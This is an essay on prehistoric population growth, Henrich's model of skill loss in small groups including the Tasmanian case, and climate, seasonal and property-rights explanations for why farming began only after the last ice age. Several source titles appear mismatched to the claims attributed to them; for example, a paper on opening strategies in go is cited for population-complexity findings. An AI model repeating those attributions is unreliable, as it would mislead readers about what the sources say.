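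Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population of the year 1 would remove the apparent speed-up between the previous 10,000 years and the following 1,500. But he pointed out that those centuries of slow growth were also some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration, so discarding them weakens the case for both sides. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, the period with the best data. He also objected that a model with three separate phases has more numbers to adjust, so it should have to fit the data much better before we prefer it.

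Christiano conceded that if growth before farming was zero, that would undermine the case for continuous acceleration. He thinks it was probably slow but above zero. Nobody can check this directly, because growth from one million people to four million in 290,000 years averages about 0.0005% a year, which no present method could distinguish from zero.

In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman defended Kremer for testing whether the errors around his line behave like random noise, which most writers on the subject don't do. He also thought Garfinkel had attacked too narrow a claim, because growth can run away to infinity as long as the growth rate rises with size, however weakly, even if it isn't proportional to size. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%, whereas in Kremer's simple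 model it would double. He was still open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and liked the radiocarbon evidence Garfinkel had gathered that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

The lower power greatly affects how much of the delay fits the curve. We can extend Roodman's curve back before 10,000 BCE if we ignore the random shocks and assume that foragers' income never changed. It would then pass through about 11,000 people in 300,000 BCE, whereas Kremer's table lists a million. The whole delay would fit the curve if the population was that small, but a population of a million would mean that something kept it from growing for most of that time. Whether the delay fits the curve therefore depends largely on the size of the early population, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

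Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is similarly cautious, judging the data for the last few thousand years a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the period since farming began, but the data for the Pleistocene are too poor to support even that conclusion.

### Why early populations hardly grew

Most accounts assume that farming made populations grow faster. Newberry reads the best dataset as showing no sustained growth among hunter-gatherers and about 0.1% a year among farmers. He also cites a genetic study that found populations growing about five times as fast after agriculture began as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. But that comparison covers hunter-gatherers only during good periods, when they were expanding. Even a fifth of the farmers' rate is far above the Pleistocene average. Hunter-gatherers' long-term growth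 was close to zero because something kept stopping or reversing it.

Data on living foragers make the same puzzle starker. UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes work by the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Raziel Davison, who studied 10 populations of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers with reliable records of births and deaths. Most such groups are growing, some quickly, without modern medicine or clean water. If early humans had grown at the same rates, even just since farming began, there would now be many orders of magnitude more people.

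Gurven and Davison calculated what it would take to bring the 10 populations to zero growth. Women in such societies usually have at least five children. For fewer births alone to stop growth, the average would have to fall to three, which is unrealistic without effective birth control. For more deaths alone to stop it, death rates would have to be higher than anyone has observed. Occasional catastrophes that killed much of the population could also stop growth, but the fastest-growing groups would need one almost every couple of years, and people who can recall several generations of local history report nothing like that. The best explanation was a combination of slightly fewer births, slightly more deaths and some catastrophes. Population would then rise for a while, crash, and rise again.

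This combination makes near-zero growth possible, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed so close to zero for so long. If a population doubles every 70 years and a catastrophe halves it every 70 years, it has no long-run growth. If the catastrophe comes every 71 years instead, the population grows by about 0.014% a year, and in 290,000 years it would multiply more than 10¹⁷ times. Births and deaths could hardly have balanced so closely by luck. Some limit must also have tightened as numbers rose, and food is the obvious one. This supports the Malthusian half of Kremer's model.

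Kremer uses population to measure technology, which works only if population is usually near the limit that technology allows. If catastrophes often kept it well below that limit, people may have known more than we would infer from their numbers, and small inventions could have accumulated for a long time without showing in any population estimate. As Collins pointed out, such crashes also set back growth, so they make a long delay more likely and the curve harder to test.

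### How much of the delay population can explain

By Kremer's figures, a small population explains a little under half of the delay. It could explain nearly all of the delay if only half a million people were alive at the start, but nobody knows the starting population well enough to say which estimate is right. Still, a small population could plausibly account for 100,000 years or more of slow change, even if early humans were capable inventors.

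Comparing separate landmasses makes it even harder to explain the timing of the delay's end by population alone. If farming had to wait until there were enough people to invent it, large landmasses should have reached that point long before small ones. In Kremer's model, the Americas lag so far behind that their population density has not even doubled by 1500. Yet farming began in Central America within a few thousand years of when it began in Western Asia and China, although the Americas had far fewer people than the Old World. A shared cause, such as climate change at the end of the ice age, would explain that timing much better than each continent's population.

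## How small groups lose what they know

In Kremer's model, progress depends on the number of inventors, and no invention is forgotten. But a skill lasts only if each generation learns it, and learners make mistakes. Suppose an island's best canoe builder finds a better way to seal a hull. Her apprentices watch her, miss some details and mostly build slightly worse canoes. If none of them equals her, the next apprentices have a poorer example to copy. The islanders could keep having good ideas for thousands of years without their canoes getting any better.

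The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) modeled this problem with an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why the people of Tasmania had the simplest technology of any known society when Europeans arrived.

### How copying errors add up

In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The typical copying loss, a, is the amount by which a learner most often falls short, and it is large for skills that are hard to work out by watching. The spread, b, measures how much learners' results differ. A large b helps because when people misunderstand a technique in many different ways, one of them occasionally improves it by accident.

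Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average of this curve is 0.577b above its peak, so the average learner falls short of the expert by a − 0.577b. But the expert was better than most of her own generation to begin with. Her lead is larger in a larger group, just as the tallest of a thousand people is usually taller than the tallest of ten. On a Gumbel curve, the best of N people is on average b × ln N above the group's average. The change in average skill is the expert's lead minus the learners' shortfall:

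change in average skill per generation = b ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when ln N = a/b − 0.577. The smallest group that can keep a skill is therefore

N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

where exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If a/b is 7, it takes about 620 learners to keep the skill. If a/b is 9, it takes about 4,550. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of b.

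| Learners | Easier skill (a/b = 7) | Harder skill (a/b = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, and starts to lose the harder one. Gifted people may still reinvent the harder skill occasionally, but Henrich points out that it would fade again each time, perhaps leaving nothing for archaeologists to find.

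In Kremer's model, a small population progresses slowly but its progress accumulates, whereas in Henrich's model, a group too small for a skill never improves at it, no matter how much time passes. A million learners split into 2,000 isolated groups of 500 could keep only what 500 learners can keep. This might help explain why a person-year seems to have added so much less to population growth before farming than after it.

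### The Tasmanian toolkit

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumes that men and women learned different skills and leaves out children and older people, which gives him about 800 learners for any one skill. His formula implies that 800 learners can keep skills with an a/b of up to about 7.3.

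Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. The people across the strait, 200 km to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. The best evidence that Tasmanians lost skills comes from bone tools, which their ancestors were making at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools meanwhile became smaller and finer, as we would expect if small groups lose only their harder skills.

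Fish bones also disappeared, about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. This evidence is less secure, because the archaeologist Everett Bassett argues that the early fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

#### Lost or abandoned?

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept out the cold better than clothes, and seals and seabirds may have been a better use of a hunter's time than fish. Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the Ona and Yahgan peoples lived in a similar or harsher climate and ate similar food. They had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn skin clothing, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. A cold coast therefore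 doesn't by itself make such tools useless. The Ona and Yahgan were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, but bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and mining ochre, all of which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues also call Tasmanian bark canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed by swimming beside them.

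In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that a tool has to be judged together with everything it was used for. Tasmanians probably used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing, and making the clothing is harder than sharpening a bone. Losing one part of a technique can also make the rest useless, since nobody can shoot a bow if nobody can make the string.

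The firm evidence of loss in Tasmania is therefore narrow. Boomerangs and spear-throwers may never have reached the island, and Henrich himself writes that Tasmanians either lost or never developed many of the missing tools. Bone tools also lasted about 6,500 years, or 260 generations, after the sea cut the island off. If the model is right, making them must have been only slightly too difficult for so small a population to sustain. Tasmania is better evidence that small, isolated populations are slow to develop new techniques than that they forget old ones.

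The Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, provide a clearer example of loss. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers visited in the early twentieth century, the islanders had only bamboo catamarans, which were too flimsy to leave the island group and useless for fishing. They had the materials for better canoes, and it is hard to believe they had no use for them. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence isn't detailed enough to show why they lost the skill.

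### Contact between groups

A band of foragers is far too small to keep a difficult skill by itself, so it depends on contact with other bands. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model to many small groups. In their simulations, children learned first from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult, and some people moved between groups.

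In Powell and colleagues' simulation, adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference to how much skill people built up over 100 generations. How close together the groups were and how far people moved mattered much more. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as densely populated as the other, people in the denser half stayed more skilled, even though anyone could cross the boundary freely. More movement had the same effect as a larger group, and it helped most with the hardest skills.

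Powell and colleagues then asked whether population density could explain when modern behaviour appeared in different places. They used genetic data to estimate how densely people lived in Europe when the Upper Palaeolithic began there, about 45,000 years ago, and when other regions reached the same density. They estimated that sub-Saharan Africa reached it about 101,000 years ago, shortly before many signs of modern behaviour appear there. Their estimate for the Middle East and North Africa was about 40,000 years ago, which also fits the archaeological evidence fairly well. The method did worse in southern Asia, where it gives a date of 52,000 years ago but the first archaeological evidence of modern behaviour is from about 30,000 years ago.

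These dates depend on a very uncertain starting figure. Powell and colleagues estimate an effective population of 2,905 for Europe, which is roughly the number of breeding people needed to account for the genetic variation. The 95% range runs from 280 to about 15,900. With a range that wide, the good match in Africa could easily be luck.

#### Still Bay and Howiesons Poort

In South Africa, signs of modern behaviour appeared and then disappeared. People at Blombos Cave were making abstract art, bone awls and shell ornaments about 75,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues date Still Bay and Howiesons Poort, two styles of stone toolmaking found at several sites, to about 70,000 to 65,000 years ago at Klasies River. Such signs of modern behaviour disappear from the record between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and become common and lasting only from about 40,000 years ago.

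Klein's proposed change in the brain 50,000 years ago is too late to explain behaviour that people had already taken up and dropped, but a fall in population might explain it. The climate worsened between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, which may have reduced the population and scattered the survivors. There is some evidence that the Howiesons Poort sites were almost deserted by 60,000 years ago. But if people died or moved away, the industry could have ended there without anyone forgetting how to make the tools.

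Powell and colleagues used genetic estimates that show no fall in population at that time, though they think the method could miss repeated crashes. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates that fit the theory even less well. In these, Africa's population was shrinking 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, just as the new behaviour appeared, and Europe's was at a low point when the Upper Palaeolithic began there.

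Henrich and colleagues reply that genetic estimates of population size can mislead. A population that splits into isolated groups can look larger than it is, a problem that also affects the genetic evidence on large animals. The same isolation makes it harder for people to learn from one another, so a population could seem to grow in the genetic record while its culture got poorer. This is a good reason to distrust the newer estimates as a test of the theory, but it also weakens the match that Powell and colleagues found in Africa.

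### Do larger populations have better tools?

Islands are a good place to test the theory because researchers can estimate how much contact each island had with others. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools from 10 Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a baited crab trap scored 16. Islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools.

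Studies of other places mostly don't link population size to tool complexity. Vaesen and colleagues identified eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Population size mattered in only two, the Pacific study and a study of 40 small farming and herding societies. In four of the other six, only environmental risk was associated with more complex tools. People seem to take more trouble over their equipment where a failed hunt could mean starvation. The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, rejects even the Tasmanian and Pacific evidence. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend years practising one craft, and neither of the two studies that found an effect accounted for this.

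Henrich and colleagues complain that the list counts similar data three times, includes a paper with no test, and leaves out eight other studies, some on languages and cities. They also object that the negative studies counted the people in each society, when the theory is about the number of people who share information. A band of 300 with many neighbours may be able to draw on the knowledge of thousands.

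That objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If researchers can't measure contact, a supporter can always explain away a small group with complex tools by supposing it had plenty of contact with its neighbours. This is less of a problem for the Pacific study, though ten societies are a small sample.

#### Experiments

In the laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. Henrich and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex, one of their co-authors, and others. The experimenters showed groups of different sizes how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex one with a high reward. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one. Experiments with knots, jigsaws and virtual totem poles also found that larger groups did better, although one earlier study found no effect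 of group size.

These results show that copying errors can make a small group lose its best technique. They are weaker evidence about foragers, who have years to learn a craft and can practise it daily. Vaesen and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets. If disease kills some of its members and the rest catch only 90, they could keep using nets and practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed.

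In a study closer to ordinary life, Adrian Bell measured the results of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their results followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. From his estimates of a and b, Bell concluded that learners could plausibly lose the skill if their teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had already lost this technique once, after European contact, and weavers had to start reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

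#### Whom people copy

The effect of population size also depends on whom people copy. If everyone learned only from a parent, a large population would have no advantage, because nobody would seek out the best canoe builder. Vaesen and colleagues argue that most learning in small societies is from parents. Henrich had allowed for this in his original paper. He calculated that if people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the minimum group size stays the same. But he assumed that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the minimum is much larger.

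Henrich and colleagues reply that children usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone better if they find one. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people say they learned most of their skills from a parent. But boys and young men also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters, and the Aka have recently taken up the crossbow, which the first users can't have learned from their parents. Even a modest amount of this kind of learning would let people benefit from a larger group.

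### What recent research adds

Recent studies have not settled the dispute. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, as in Henrich's equation. But it also cites evidence that music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations, and that large groups sometimes become less innovative. Some of the models it discusses suggest that how people are connected matters more than how many there are, much as Powell and colleagues found in their simulations.

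Part of the disagreement may be about what "complexity" means. *Through Time and Across Traits* proposes separate measures for the number of steps in making a tool, the number of parts in it, how carefully people chose the raw material and the size of the worked pieces. It also distinguishes these from the variety of tools in a toolkit. Tasmanian toolkits had very little variety, but a bone point takes few steps to make, so its disappearance doesn't necessarily mean that Tasmanians could no longer do difficult work.

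Similar losses occur in birds. *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity* reports that Dupont's larks have a smaller range of songs where their populations are small. This supports the idea that small populations keep less of what they learn, although a song doesn't have to do a physical job as a canoe does.

The evidence for Henrich's mechanism is good, but the evidence that it held back early humans is much weaker. Copying errors can destroy skills in small groups, but nobody has shown how often they did so in the Pleistocene, because archaeologists can't count the learners or measure how much contact they had.

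### What this means for the power of a mind

*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) reports that Henrich also attributes human dominance to accumulated culture, not individual cleverness. He assumes in his model that people everywhere have the same abilities. He suggests that larger or more sociable groups may have given modern humans better technology than Neanderthals. If so, the heavy losses of large animals after modern humans reached Eurasia are weaker evidence for the value of a slightly better brain.

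But the model can also support the view that small gains in intelligence bring large returns. The copying loss, a, depends on the learner as well as the skill, because someone who understands a demonstration better will lose less of it. If a falls by 22%, from 9 to 7, while b stays at 1, about 620 people can keep a skill that would otherwise need about 4,550. A modest improvement in learning could therefore help as much as a sevenfold increase in the number of learners. Nobody knows how much cleverer people would have to be to achieve it, and better teaching could have the same effect without any change in the brain.

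A skill that passes from one person to only one other is very fragile, however clever the learners are. When N is 1, ln N is zero, and average skill falls in every generation unless a is less than 0.577b. If nothing were lost in copying, so that a was zero, the skill would survive even in a chain of single learners. How much a mind can accomplish therefore depends on how many others it can learn from and how much knowledge survives each time it is passed on. For nearly all of the delay, people had no writing, so a technique that everyone in a group had forgotten could return only if someone reinvented it or learned it from another group.

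## Why farming began so late

Small populations and lost skills can explain why people progressed slowly, but not why farming began on several continents soon after the last ice age. Several researchers think the climate had prevented farming until then. Antonello applies this idea to the sapient paradox and suggests that settling down made no sense during the ice age. If so, climate would explain why nobody settled earlier, which Renfrew's account does not.

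Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that the ice-age climate changed too quickly for farming to develop. In their view, once the climate settled, farming was bound to spread in the long run, because farmers can feed more people on the same land than foragers can and will eventually outnumber them.

### The ice-age climate

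The climate appears to have been much less stable during the last ice age than in the last 11,600 years. Evidence comes from Greenland, where snow turns to ice in layers, and the mix of heavier and lighter oxygen in each layer depends on the temperature at the time. Even in ice 80,000 years old, researchers can pick out events that lasted little more than a decade. During the ice age, warm and cold spells hundreds or thousands of years long often began and ended abruptly, with spikes of heat or cold that lasted a decade or two. Dust in the ice shows that the climate was also very dry.

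Other places had similar swings. Off central California, the sea temperature rose and fell by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Sediments from the Arabian Sea, southern Italy and the tropical Atlantic show changes that match those in Greenland.

Ice-age plants also had less carbon dioxide. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice from the last ice age contain about 190 parts per million, and those from the start of the Holocene contain about 250. *Uncooling the planet* gives similar figures, 180 to 200 at the coldest times and about 270 later. At these levels, plants grow less when there is less carbon dioxide. Ice-age plants had more pores in their leaves to take in carbon dioxide, and they lost more water through them in a climate that was already dry.

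Richerson and colleagues estimate that weather now destroys roughly 10% of a country's crops, and they suggest that disasters we see once a century might have come once a decade in the ice age. If harvests fail at random once a century, a village with enough spare grain to survive one failed harvest but not two in a row would run out of grain about once in 10,000 years, compared with about once a century if harvests fail once a decade. Foragers could cope better by switching foods. The people of California, for example, gathered acorns from several kinds of oak and turned to less popular kinds when their favourites failed.

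Farming also took a long time to develop. People had to find plants worth the effort, learn to make a balanced diet from them and reorganise their year around them. In northern Iraq, one of the fastest cases, the move from ordinary foraging to the farming village of Jarmo took about 4,000 years. During the ice age, the climate often changed in less time than that, and wild plants moved with it, so people would have had to start again with different plants.

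This account has some weak points. The ice cores can't show how harvests varied from one year to the next, and the estimate of crop losses assumes that variability increased about as much in warmer regions as in Greenland. Richerson and colleagues also couldn't tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or instability mattered most. "Impossible" may be too strong, since *Let's go fishing* reports new evidence that people were cultivating wild cereals before the Pleistocene ended. But we would expect short-lived attempts if the climate kept interrupting them.

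A cold spell near the end of the ice age helps separate the effects of climate from those of low carbon dioxide. From about 14,500 years ago, during a warm and fairly stable period, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When a cold, unstable climate returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to moving around. After the climate settled again about 11,600 years ago, people began to domesticate the same plants. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so a shortage of it can't explain why the Natufians left their villages.

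Some archaeologists instead think the hardship of the cold spell drove the Natufians to try cultivation. Richerson and colleagues reply that the last ice age had about 15 similar swings, and none led to farming anywhere.

### Farming in regions without contact

The best evidence for an outside trigger is that people in different parts of the world began farming at nearly the same time without learning it from one another. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, uses a strict list of seven independent origins, from roughly 12,000 to 5,000 years ago: the Fertile Crescent of south-western Asia, northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven, with several more suggested, and *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* counts a dozen. Stricter lists often omit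 New Guinea, which *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* includes as part of Near Oceania.

| Region | Early evidence | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| South-western Asia | Domesticated cereals | 12,000 to 11,000 |
| Mexico | Squash | about 10,000 |
| Mexico | Maize | about 9,000 |
| Northern China | Well-developed farming | about 8,500 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot and other local plants | about 6,000 |

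The dates depend on the definition of farming, because people can grow a plant for a long time before it changes. *Unravelling domestication* reports that the millets of northern China had evolved to suit life among people by 6,500 years ago, about 2,000 years after the farming sites in the table. Matranga dates the crops of eastern North America to 4,500 years ago, which is also later than the date in the table.

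The first and last origins on Matranga's list are 7,000 years apart. That is longer than written history, but only 2.4% of the 288,000 years between the first anatomically modern humans and the first farms. The gap is still only about 15% of the time between the dispersal out of Africa, 60,000 years ago, and the first farms. If seven regions had each begun farming at a random moment in the last 60,000 years, the chance of all seven doing so in the last 12,000 would be about 1 in 78,000.

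These odds exaggerate the case for a trigger. Farming spreads, and people who have learned it from their neighbours can't invent it independently. Crops from south-western Asia reached the Atlantic coast of Europe in about 4,000 years. Independent origins on a single landmass will therefore tend to be close together in time, whatever caused the first one.

The Americas are a better test, because nobody there could have learned farming from the Old World. People reached North America about 16,000 years ago and were growing squash in Mexico about 6,000 years later, whereas their relatives in Asia had gone without farming for tens of thousands of years. The time needed to learn about local plants can't explain that long delay, since the first Americans arrived through Siberia and had to learn about Mexican plants from scratch. A change in conditions that affected both hemispheres explains the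 timing better than the idea that people everywhere had just become clever enough.

Climate still can't fully explain the dates. The peoples of Australia and California did not take up farming before Europeans arrived, although the Holocene climate suited it in much of California. *Unravelling domestication* argues that no single cause can account for farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. That is a good reason to look for local causes in each place where farming began, but a worldwide obstacle could still explain why it didn't begin anywhere earlier.

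### What early farming cost

People may also have had little reason to farm. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) estimated how many calories foragers and farmers produced per hour of work. He used archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. Bowles's employer, the Santa Fe Institute (2011), reported that foragers produced about 50% more per hour. The Associated Press (2011) reported a slightly larger difference, with farming producing about three-fifths as much food as foraging. The estimates are rough because Bowles had to use people who lived thousands of years later as stand-ins for the first farmers.

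Skeletons support the view that farmers lived worse in some ways. Farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had more joint disease. In the central Ohio valley, hunter-gatherers averaged 165 cm, and farmers were about 3 cm shorter. But farmers' bones also suggest that they starved less often. A child who starts growing again after a period of hunger can develop marks in the long bones called Harris lines. The Ohio hunter-gatherers had 11 of these on average, and the farmers had four. Matranga cites counts for seven pairs of populations before and after farming, and the lines became much rarer in five of them.

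Farming could still spread if it made groups stronger while leaving their members worse off. A field feeds more people than the same area of wild land, even if each person works harder. Bowles thinks farming succeeded at first mainly because of its social, military and demographic advantages, though *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that the first farming populations grew no faster than some foraging populations.

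### Population, seasons and property

Other explanations put less weight on the end of the ice age, or give it a different role. The anthropologist Mark Cohen argued in 1977 that the human population rose slowly until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues object that populations reach their limits far too quickly for this to explain the date. They use the logistic equation:

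growth rate of N = r × (1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the largest population the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Growth slows as N approaches K, so N/K measures how crowded people are. If r is only 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of K reaches 99% of K in about 920 years. Starting from 10,000 people, foragers could fill the whole Old World in about 1,400 years.

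People should therefore have been short of food many times in the ice age, but none of these shortages led to farming. Frequent disasters could have kept the population lower, but then there would have been less crowding to drive invention. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* describes a modelling study that also counts against Cohen's argument. In every known centre, farming arose when conditions were improving and the land could support more people.

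#### Storing food for the winter

Matranga thinks stronger seasons led people to farm. Slow changes in the tilt of the Earth and the shape of its orbit alter the contrast between summer and winter. By 12,000 years ago, seasonal differences in sunlight in the northern hemisphere were greater than they had been for 50,000 years. Where winters or dry seasons were harsh, people had more reason to store food, which meant staying near their stores. Once they had settled, they could more easily learn to grow plants.

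In his model, a band can move between a hill and a valley. Suppose the hill yields 1.8 units of food in summer and 0.2 in winter, while the valley yields nothing in summer and 0.3 in winter. A band that moves gets 2.1 units a year but almost starves in winter. A band that stays on the hill gets only 2 units, but it can store the summer surplus and eat 1 unit in each season. Settling is better even though people eat less in total, which fits the evidence that farmers were shorter but had fewer Harris lines. If the seasons were milder, moving would be better.

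Matranga compared this theory with simulated climates for the last 22,000 years. Farming began about 1,500 years earlier where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger. For a place with average seasons, an extra 8°C also raised the odds of inventing farming in a given 500-year period from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 700, but this second result rests on only seven inventions. The order of events in the archaeological record doesn't always fit the theory either. In Mexico, people grew some crops before they settled or stored much food. In Japan, the Jomon people lived in settled villages 11,000 years ago, but their first clearly domesticated plants appeared only about 3,000 years ago.

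Matranga objects to other climate theories on the grounds that people near the equator had suitable conditions for tens of thousands of years and didn't farm. Richerson and colleagues can reply that tropical rainfall varied greatly during the ice age and that carbon dioxide was low everywhere. Still, seasons may help explain where farming began first, even if the end of the ice age determined when it became possible.

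#### Owning the harvest

*Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (Bowles and Choi, 2013) argues that farming also required a new system of property rights. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared their food widely. If one member of a band of 25 planted a field and everyone shared the harvest equally, the farmer would get only 4% of it. Private ownership would solve this problem, but it was hard to enforce before farming because game and wild plants were scattered over a large area and hard to guard.

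Bowles estimates that farming wasn't far more productive than foraging. If it had been, people might have taken it up anyway. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) suggests that the first farmers came from rare groups of settled hunter-gatherers who already recognised private possession. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* (2015) describes another paper that also gives property rights a role, along with small groups and conservatism.

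Bowles and Choi find little support for the idea that a worsening climate drove people to farm. Their finding is compatible with the view of Richerson and colleagues that an improving climate allowed it. Property could explain why foragers with suitable plants still didn't farm, but it doesn't explain by itself why the first farmers appeared after the ice age on both sides of the Pacific. For that to happen, something must have allowed more groups to settle at about the same time, and a steadier climate could have done so.

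### The warm period before the last ice age

None of these explanations easily accounts for why nobody farmed during the warm period between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans already existed, and the climate was much like today's. Carbon dioxide was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

Richerson and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The first is that the climate may have been less stable than it looks. An Antarctic ice core shows a short peak of warmth in each of the last four warm periods before the Holocene, whereas the Holocene has a long plateau. A Greenland core also suggests large swings around 125,000 years ago, but that part of the ice may have shifted, and a nearby core does not match it. However, other records available in 2001 suggested that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. If people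 then had moved toward farming as fast as the people who founded Jarmo did, 10,000 stable years would have been more than enough.

Their other answer was that people were not yet mentally or culturally capable of farming. They wrote in 2001, when modern skeletons were thought to go back only about 130,000 years. The oldest known fossils are now much older, but fully modern minds may have come later than modern skeletons, so this answer could still be right. If minds were not ready 125,000 years ago, though, climate alone does not explain why farming began so late.

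A small population is another possible reason. Modern humans had not yet spread across most of the world, so fewer groups could have begun farming. Even in the Holocene, some regions went more than 11,000 years without inventing farming. If only a few hundred thousand people were alive, scattered in groups that often lost what they knew, they could easily have missed one opportunity to start farming.

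Population pressure does worse on this test, because foragers could have filled the land within the first one or two thousand years of the warm period. Matranga's simulated climates don't go back far enough to test his theory on that period. But he thinks stronger northern seasons ended the last ice age by melting the ice in summer. If they ended the previous ice age in the same way, people around 125,000 years ago had the same reason to store food. Bowles and Choi could say that no group had yet settled and developed private property. That would fit the lack of farming, but it wouldn't explain why nobody had settled.

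How much of the delay climate can explain therefore depends on when the delay began. If it began when modern humans dispersed from Africa, no long warm period came between then and the Holocene, so climate could explain the whole wait for farming. If it began 300,000 years ago, ice ages could still explain most of it, since the climate was about as unstable in earlier ice ages as in the last one. But something else must have prevented farming in the warm periods between them.

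### Intelligence and the environment

If climate determined when farming began, the delay reflects the environment, not the returns to intelligence. The delay is then no reason to think people were slow to see the benefits of farming, which were few if Bowles is right.

But ice-age people also failed to overcome the climate. They hunted mammoths in Siberia and crossed the sea to Australia, yet they found no way to make crops reliable enough to live on. Richerson and colleagues think that farming in such a climate would be a considerable challenge even with modern technology. Someone who believes in steep returns to intelligence could still argue that cleverer people might have managed it by breeding hardier plants or digging irrigation canals. The delay is evidence that the environment can stop intelligent people for a very long time, but it doesn't show how much more intelligence or knowledge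 they would have needed.

If Cohen were right, people could have invented farming earlier but had no need to. In Matranga's theory, people on several continents found similar solutions to similar problems, which he takes as evidence that all humans share a great capacity for innovation. For Bowles and Choi, the obstacle was the lack of agreement among neighbours about who owned the harvest. Even a forager who understood how seeds grow would have gone hungry if everyone else ate the crop.

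Even with a good climate, farming took a long time to develop. The 4,000 years before Jarmo were about 160 generations of people as intelligent as we are. The delay may be partly because experiments were slow, especially since a bad year could make a good method look like a failure.

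## How people made discoveries before science

A farmer who tries new ways of sowing gets one result a year, or about 40 in a working life. This is an experimental bottleneck, where progress is limited by how long experiments take rather than how fast people think. If bottlenecks like this held people back before science, greater intelligence would have helped them only a little. But people may also have been slow because they tried the wrong things or misread the results, in which case better thinking could have saved thousands of years.

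### Why some knowledge can't be reasoned out

People can't work out facts that nothing around them reveals, however clever they are. A food may take years to make anyone ill, and the cause may be a substance that nobody can see or taste. People with barely enough to eat also can't risk many trials when a failed one ruins a harvest or kills someone.

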